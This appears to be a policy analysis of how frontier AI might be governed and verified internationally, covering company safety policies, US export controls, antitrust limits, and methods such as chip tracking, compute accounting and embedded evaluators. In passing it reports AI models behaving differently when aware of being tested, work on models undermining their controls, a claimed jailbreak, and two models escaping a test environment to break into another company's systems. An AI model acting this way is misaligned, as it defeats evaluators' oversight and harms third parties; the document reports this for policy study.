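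The group's tenth session, on 7–11 December, is its last five working days before it must report to a review conference in 2027 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). The October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* mainly recommends, on verification, creating another working group, open to all members, which would develop possible measures and also decide by consensus. Even if the current group succeeds, then, its agreement would not bring inspectors into any laboratory.

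The same draft encourages governments to test verification measures in close cooperation with industry and to pass the results to the new group. Such trials could give drug companies an early role in designing inspections, as chemical companies had, and would show whether managed access can protect a valuable strain. But the trials would be voluntary, and unless states call a special conference, the new group would not report until the following review conference, expected in 2032.

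## What changes when private companies own frontier AI?

When governments agreed to limit battleships in 1922, they owned the ships, whereas a rule on frontier AI covers models owned by companies, which decide who may use them and on what terms. Governments can therefore make only weaker promises to each other about AI. But they still have power over their own companies. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models.

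### State responsibility for private conduct

Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using public powers granted by law, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this alone did not make it responsible for their abuses.

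If an army uses a commercial model to choose targets, the strikes are the state's own acts, whoever built the model. But if a criminal gang uses the same model to attack a foreign hospital, neither the gang's conduct nor the developer's is normally attributable to a state. The hospital's government could complain only that the developer's home state had failed in its duty of due diligence, which states have not defined even for ordinary hacking. The duty is even less clear for AI, because the gang may be in a third country and the developer may discover what its model can do only after releasing it.

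States are not generally responsible for what their private companies do, but a treaty can change that. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities, so the United States is responsible for SpaceX's satellites. States could write a similar rule for frontier AI but have not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, including helping anyone make a chemical weapon. But a company whose model produced instructions for making a nerve agent would probably not have meant to help, and it would have no chemicals for inspectors to count. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW, which implements the treaty, cannot make an AI company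 submit its safety tests to outside review or consult anyone before releasing a model. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that AI tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design, and it wants AI companies to work with it.

Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI, have advertised for their own specialists in such weapons. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors who answer to a chief executive. The comparison somewhat overstates their independence, because they check a product that their own employer wants to sell, while OPCW inspectors check other people's factories.

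### Who receives a dangerous capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access for defensive use to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

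Under two of the UN's eleven cyber norms, states should curb the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report software flaws. Here a company did both, using its own criteria. This was probably much safer than a general release. But all eleven launch partners were American, and foreign governments had no right to a say in whose systems got priority. Another owner could have sold the model to everyone, or to a single intelligence agency.

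In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the list, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But on 2 June, after further work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

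A restriction by one company mainly delays wider access to a capability. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards. In October it opened its strongest models to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. A lasting limit on who gets such capabilities would have to cover every developer, including the least careful.

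### Rules that a company writes for itself

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Most of the companies promise to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The policies differ in what the company would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

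| What the policy sets conditions for halting | Companies, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Both development and release | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

None of the twelve companies is Chinese, and all of them reserve the right to revise their policies. Anthropic revised its policy two months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment.

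The company argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

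Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. These promises resemble arms control without a treaty because they depend on what rivals do. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply, a problem it shares with states that suspect each other of secretly arming.

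In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund partly defend the change. The earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent ones, so the promise to pause was never as firm as many people believed. They think it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also welcome its new risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. But the company still largely grades itself, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and offer nothing in return.

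The point about honesty is persuasive, but it also shows how little such policies can be relied on. Anthropic, the first company to publish one, concluded that it could not keep the most demanding part alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. The chief executive and a designated safety officer can propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a separate trust. The public need not see the new text until the day it takes effect, whereas a state must give 90 days' notice to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention.

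The policy also had little to do with the company's biggest release decision of the year. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities. The company was more careful than version 3.0 required, which is reassuring about its judgement but gives less reason to rely on written policies to predict what a company will do.

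Some laws now partly bind companies to their own safety rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that broke its own rules would be breaking the law, though it could rewrite the rules first.

### The government as customer and regulator

The US Defense Department's contract with Anthropic barred it from using the company's models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the department tried to remove both limits. ASIS International's *Legal Report* describes the contract, and Tom's Hardware gives most of the early dates.

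| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Anthropic signs and then renews the contract, with both limits |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues a memorandum on the terms of all the department's AI contracts |
| Late February | Talks collapse over the department's demand for "any lawful use" |
| 27 February | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company receives formal notice on 3 March |
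| 27 August | A federal judge, Rita Lin, rules the designation unlawful |

The designation, which the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, barred contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Trump separately told federal agencies to drop the company's tools. Lin found that the government had acted to punish a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

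The outcome is still unclear. After the ruling, a senior official insisted that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The official may have meant a second designation under a different statute, which Anthropic is fighting in another court. Lin's ruling concerned retaliation, so it did not decide who should set the limits on military use.

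A government that buys a technology has less reason to restrict it, and can use its purchases to punish a company that sets its own restrictions. But the government may also need that company. By late April, two months after the designation, the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use Anthropic's technology again, because they wanted Mythos.

For a time, the contract limited American use of autonomous weapons more specifically than anything the United States had accepted in Geneva. But it limited only one supplier's product, and Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the department struck new deals with other frontier companies. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that Congress should protect Americans from mass surveillance by law rather than leave them dependent on "the whims of private companies". That seems right, and it applies to autonomous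 weapons too, because a company can trade away a contract term as easily as it can revise a safety policy.

### How governments can reach the companies

Private ownership also has advantages for anyone making rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments need to deal with only five to ten very large companies, because training a frontier model costs too much for anyone else. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A government could therefore require developers to accept oversight before letting them accumulate chips.

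Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so two governments could regulate them through ordinary domestic law. China already requires many public AI services to be assessed before launch. Belfield's argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many small sites, would weaken it.

The clearest demonstration of this power came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused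 a request to pause the release.

The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

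No treaty body has ever acted so fast against a private company. The government needed no new law, although Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that in August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it.

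The June episode suggests that the United States could keep an international promise about its companies' models if it made one. It is less reassuring as an example for other states. The rule treated an ally's hospital the same as a hostile intelligence agency because both were foreign. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that the shutdown gave foreign governments and companies a reason not to build on American AI. Because the review framework is secret, other governments cannot tell what would trigger another order.

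The US government can also restrict Chinese companies' access to hardware. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips that they could not import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The rule may slow Chinese developers down, but it is a unilateral measure, and China has promised nothing in return.

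### The White House Accord

At home, the administration has mostly preferred promises from companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

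At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

These deadlines are firmer than those the United States and China have set for their AI dialogue, and outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor. But Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The companies' agreement to meet regularly and set common standards also exposes them to a legal risk that governments do not face.

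### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its AI development alone for any reason, but if rivals agree to slow down together, their customers can argue that the agreement deprived them of better products.

Four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a lawsuit in California on 18 September alleging that four AI companies had made an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers trace the agreement largely to 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the heads of the other three AI businesses publicly agreed. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions.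 Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for one.

The lawsuit may well fail, because public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a deal. But if there was a deal, a good motive would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Official encouragement is not much of a defence either. In 1940 the court ruled that oil companies would have had no immunity for fixing prices even if officials had tacitly approved.

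Antitrust law makes it harder for the industry to solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and leaves more of the work to governments. Companies can still lawfully lobby together for a rule that slows them all down, and obey it once it exists. A statutory exemption from antitrust law would also help, but it would have to be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss safety could otherwise use the meetings to divide up the market.

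### Models that nobody can recall

Everything that Anthropic did with Mythos depended on keeping the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. A company that keeps them on its own servers can refuse a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done with some of their models, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

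A developer that has published a model's weights may still own the copyright, and its licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer cannot see who is breaking the terms or switch off their copies. A letter like Lutnick's would achieve nothing, because the company would have nothing left to withdraw. Any rule on such a model has to take effect before publication. Afterwards, a government can only pursue individual users or limit their access to chips, and limiting access becomes less effective as chips improve and smaller models become more capable.

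Open release lets researchers study a model without the developer's permission, and lets a small country use it without fearing that Washington will cut it off. The June shutdown made the second benefit more compelling. The more freely the United States uses its power over closed models, the more reason other countries have to prefer models that nobody can cut off.

### What would remain under state ownership

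If governments ran the frontier laboratories themselves, antitrust law would no longer be an obstacle to an agreement to slow down. The laboratories' conduct would also count as the state's own if they became government agencies. Buying the companies would not be enough, because international law usually treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. Governments would probably also publish fewer model weights, since they seldom give away capabilities they consider militarily useful.

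Someone would still have to decide who gets a dangerous capability, and governments have not always chosen well. The National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after learning that its tool for doing so had been stolen. In 2017 hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea used that flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A state laboratory with a model like Mythos might have kept secret many of the flaws it found.

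Like companies, states can abandon their own rules. The United States, for example, could drop its pledge on anti-satellite tests. States also race for much the same reason as companies. Anthropic argues that a careful developer must keep up with careless ones, much as Bessent argues that the United States must stay ahead of China.

State ownership would remove the conflict between customer and regulator, but it would also remove a useful check. Researchers in an army's own laboratory could hardly have refused to let the army build autonomous weapons and then won in court. The public knows the terms of the dispute largely because a private company had a reason to disclose them. Outsiders usually learn far less about state programmes, such as the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons.

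A government can also have some control over a model it does not own, for example by vetting the model's first users. Vetting alone would probably not make the company's conduct attributable to the state under the 2001 rules. But a state's duty to prevent harm depends on what it knows, and a government that has reviewed a model and approved its customers can hardly claim that it did not know what the model could do.

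## How much of a rule on frontier AI could be verified?

Governments could already find most of the world's large AI data centres. Methods for checking what runs inside a known data centre will probably take several more years to engineer, and armies may never accept checks on how they use a finished model. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore be easier to verify if it limited how developers build models rather than how people use them.

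Three reports set out most of the methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimate which agreements states could verify today and which after five years of serious effort.

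| A rule might require that | Inspectors would use | They would learn | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| States declare their large AI sites | Chip records, visits, satellites | The number and location of chips | Now for large sites |
| Nobody trains a model above an agreed size | Compute accounting, re-running samples, sensors | The model, data and code, unless secure equipment does the checking | In a few years, or sooner with very open access |
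| A model passes a stated test | A secure computer that runs the test | Only the result, if the computer is secure | Now for commercial models, later between rivals |
| A data centre runs only approved models | Samples of requests and answers | Customers' data, unless secure equipment does the checking | In a few years |
| Armies keep AI out of certain decisions | Access to weapons and their software | Military secrets | Not foreseeably |

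### Finding the computers

Inspectors can look for data centres or track the chips that go into them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The concentrated supply chain also makes chips easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for printing the most advanced circuits.

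Under a chip register, the manufacturer would record each chip when it left the factory, and the owner would declare where it was installed. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and put up cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately because it needs no new technology. The register would show how much computing power a country has, but not what the chips are calculating.

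Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message, and the chip would use a secret key to prove its identity when it replied. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method needs no visit and reveals only a rough location. But it depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips first need better protection against tampering.

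A register is less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the biggest sites and used public sources.

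Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw such loads, and a foreign government would need the company's cooperation to see the records.

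Small sites are hard to find, but that matters only under some rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a set number of calculations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a site with 10,000 of them needs about eight years to reach 10²⁷, a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on the loosest of these bans but not on the strictest.

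The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites ten times as large, though they think hiding one would be difficult.

### Compute accounting

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that no one is using them for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart's main method is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator explains how it used its chips and shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation.

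Here is an example with invented numbers. A treaty bans training runs of more than 3 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares 5.2 million for serving customers and 1.6 million for small training runs, which leaves 0.4 million unexplained, far too little for a banned run.

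But the operator may have lied about the declared work. To fit in a banned run, it would have to falsify at least 2.6 million of the 6.8 million declared chip-hours, or 38%. If inspectors test ten declared chip-hours chosen at random, and each test is reliable, the probability that they find no false ones is at most 0.62¹⁰, which is less than 1%.

The unexplained time is harder to deal with because it accumulates. After eight months it comes to 3.2 million chip-hours, enough for a banned run. To rule out a run spread over a year, inspectors would have to reduce the total unexplained time across all sites that could work together to less than 0.25 million chip-hours a month. Better algorithms make this harder still. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, they would need only 0.3 million chip-hours, which a single month's unexplained time would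 cover.

Inspectors can check declared training by repeating a sample of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model as training proceeds. The inspector resumes training from one copy, using the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Small differences are normal because chips do not all round numbers the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this method for customers who want to check a cloud company's work. This version divides the training into blocks that customers can check separately, and accepts results within a small tolerance.

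But whoever repeats the training needs the model, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore want it done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they admit is "a tall order".

### Instruments and people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including instruments that check declared work and people who might know that a declaration is false. They consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so the layers would not cover a university laboratory.

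| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, which the declared work must match | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
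| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through a protected channel | It may fail if few people know, or if they are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other country | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

They think each layer could verify compliance alone if states fully developed it, but they recommend using several because each has different weaknesses. The three technical layers still need a good deal of research to stop a determined state from getting round them.

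Sensors are not yet reliable enough to verify a rule on AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, it would mislabel about 50 jobs a week in a data centre that ran 1,000, and power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Accuracy would probably also be lower at a site whose operator wanted to mislead the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can be conclusive against a well-resourced state. Researchers are still working on the method, most recently in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

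Network taps are at about the same stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic in and out of a group of chips in a way both sides could trust, but the design is only schematic. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. Those results should be better evidence than a demonstration by the inventors.

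Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what a group of chips can do, which may be simpler than monitoring what they do. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. They could still answer customers' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of it. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the code. Scher and Thiergart also favour placing a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip to check its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

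The human layers of verification are available now, and defectors did much to expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. But the Soviet defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, came forward 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect, and a secret AI project would finish much sooner than that. Whistleblowing is probably more useful at companies whose employees often change jobs and talk to journalists than inside an intelligence agency, so it would reveal more about some countries than others.

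### Proving that a model passed a test

Suppose two governments agree to let companies release only models that do not help a novice make a biological weapon. To check the other's compliance, a government has to know that the model being tested is the one the company will release. It also has to run the test without seeing the model and without showing the company the questions, because the questions may contain dangerous knowledge and the company could train the model to pass.

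Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, offers a partial solution. It runs approved code on data that nobody can look at and releases only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The participants could all inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to reveal its data to the others.

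Harack thinks regulators and companies could use this approach at scale today. But he would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because the manufacturers did not design it to withstand an attack by a country like the United States or China. The trial was also cooperative, since all three participants wanted the approach to work.

For rival states, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard. While a developer trained a model, the developer's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that identify data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the model and data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints would show that they were the originals. Code approved by both sides would then check the model and data and report only whether they complied. This resembles the factory sensor used under the INF Treaty. The data centre is so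 far only a design, but if it worked, it would greatly weaken the argument that AI cannot be inspected safely.

Secure equipment can show that a model achieved a certain score, but not that the score is meaningful. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Evaluators can sometimes detect this awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so good results are becoming harder to interpret.

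### Outside evaluators in the companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security and the models they use only internally. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. A rival government would presumably want that level before it limited its own developers, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

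The companies moved some way in this direction in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving staff from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

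Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them. METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

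OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four can see source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

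OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, and critics say the company's new safety program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

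*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes terms that also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how that weakens its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much a report leaves out.

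These arrangements go deeper than chemical plant inspections but are much less secure. Apollo stays for months, compared with a few days for an OPCW inspector. But AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the agreement, whereas the OPCW chooses which plants to visit. Legislation could change that. In June, two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require frontier developers to obtain audits from designated verification organisations, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

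### Checking how a model is used

Inspectors can verify rules about how a model is used only if they know about every running copy, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside known data centres and monitoring those data centres closely.

In that case, inspectors could check fairly simple claims, such as one of Amodo's examples, that a data centre is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. The inspector would take a sample of requests and answers, give the same requests to the approved model and see whether the answers matched. Baker and colleagues list the natural variation in a model's answers as a problem to solve, but they outline ways to control it.

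It is much harder to check what the answers are for. To find out whether a customer was planning a cyber attack or testing its own defences, an inspector would have to read the customer's requests, and might still not be able to tell. Even METR, which has the best access any outsider is known to have, does not see customer data at Anthropic. A government would be very unlikely to show a rival the requests of its intelligence analysts.

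Rules on AI-enabled weapons are harder still to verify, because the weapons move around, work away from any data centre and contain military secrets. Harack and colleagues, who are otherwise rather optimistic about verification, rate the verifiability of such rules as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of effort. The treaty that states have discussed in Geneva would therefore be hard to verify. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be even harder, because machines may hold no record of whether a human was really involved in a decision.

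A more speculative idea is to build the rule into the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Where the authors disagree

Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon. Harack and colleagues say that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today, though they could be within five years. They differ mainly in how much access they expect states to allow. Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors where the technology is missing, while Harack and colleagues assume that even very sensitive sites will need checks that protect their secrets. The assumption made by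 Harack and colleagues fits the history of arms control better, since governments have usually refused intrusive inspections even when they wanted an agreement.

They also disagree about small sites. Harack and colleagues expect their methods to work even though they assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips will become intractable as training needs less compute. Both may be right, but about different chips. A register could track every chip made after it began, even to a small site, but it would be much less reliable for the millions already in use, a number that grows each year without a register.

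Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident than Scher and Thiergart about sites that inspectors already know. They reason that inspectors who cannot establish what the chips are doing can always have the power cut. This is technically true, but it leaves out politics. It is hard to imagine the United States or China switching off a large data centre because a rival's inspectors were unsure what its chips were doing.

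Many of these authors work for organisations that worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and they want verification to succeed. They are open about the unsolved problems, but their time estimates all assume a serious effort that governments have not yet made.

### The request of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for something close to such an effort. In a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", the signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need a way to gain time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore want the United States to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz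 reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who signed it, has also reprinted it.

The statement's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

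Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher also works, said that the statement played down the danger. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" is vague enough to mean many different policies. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, but it is a problem for anyone who has to build the tools, because a limit on the size of training runs needs different equipment from a rule that companies must test their models.

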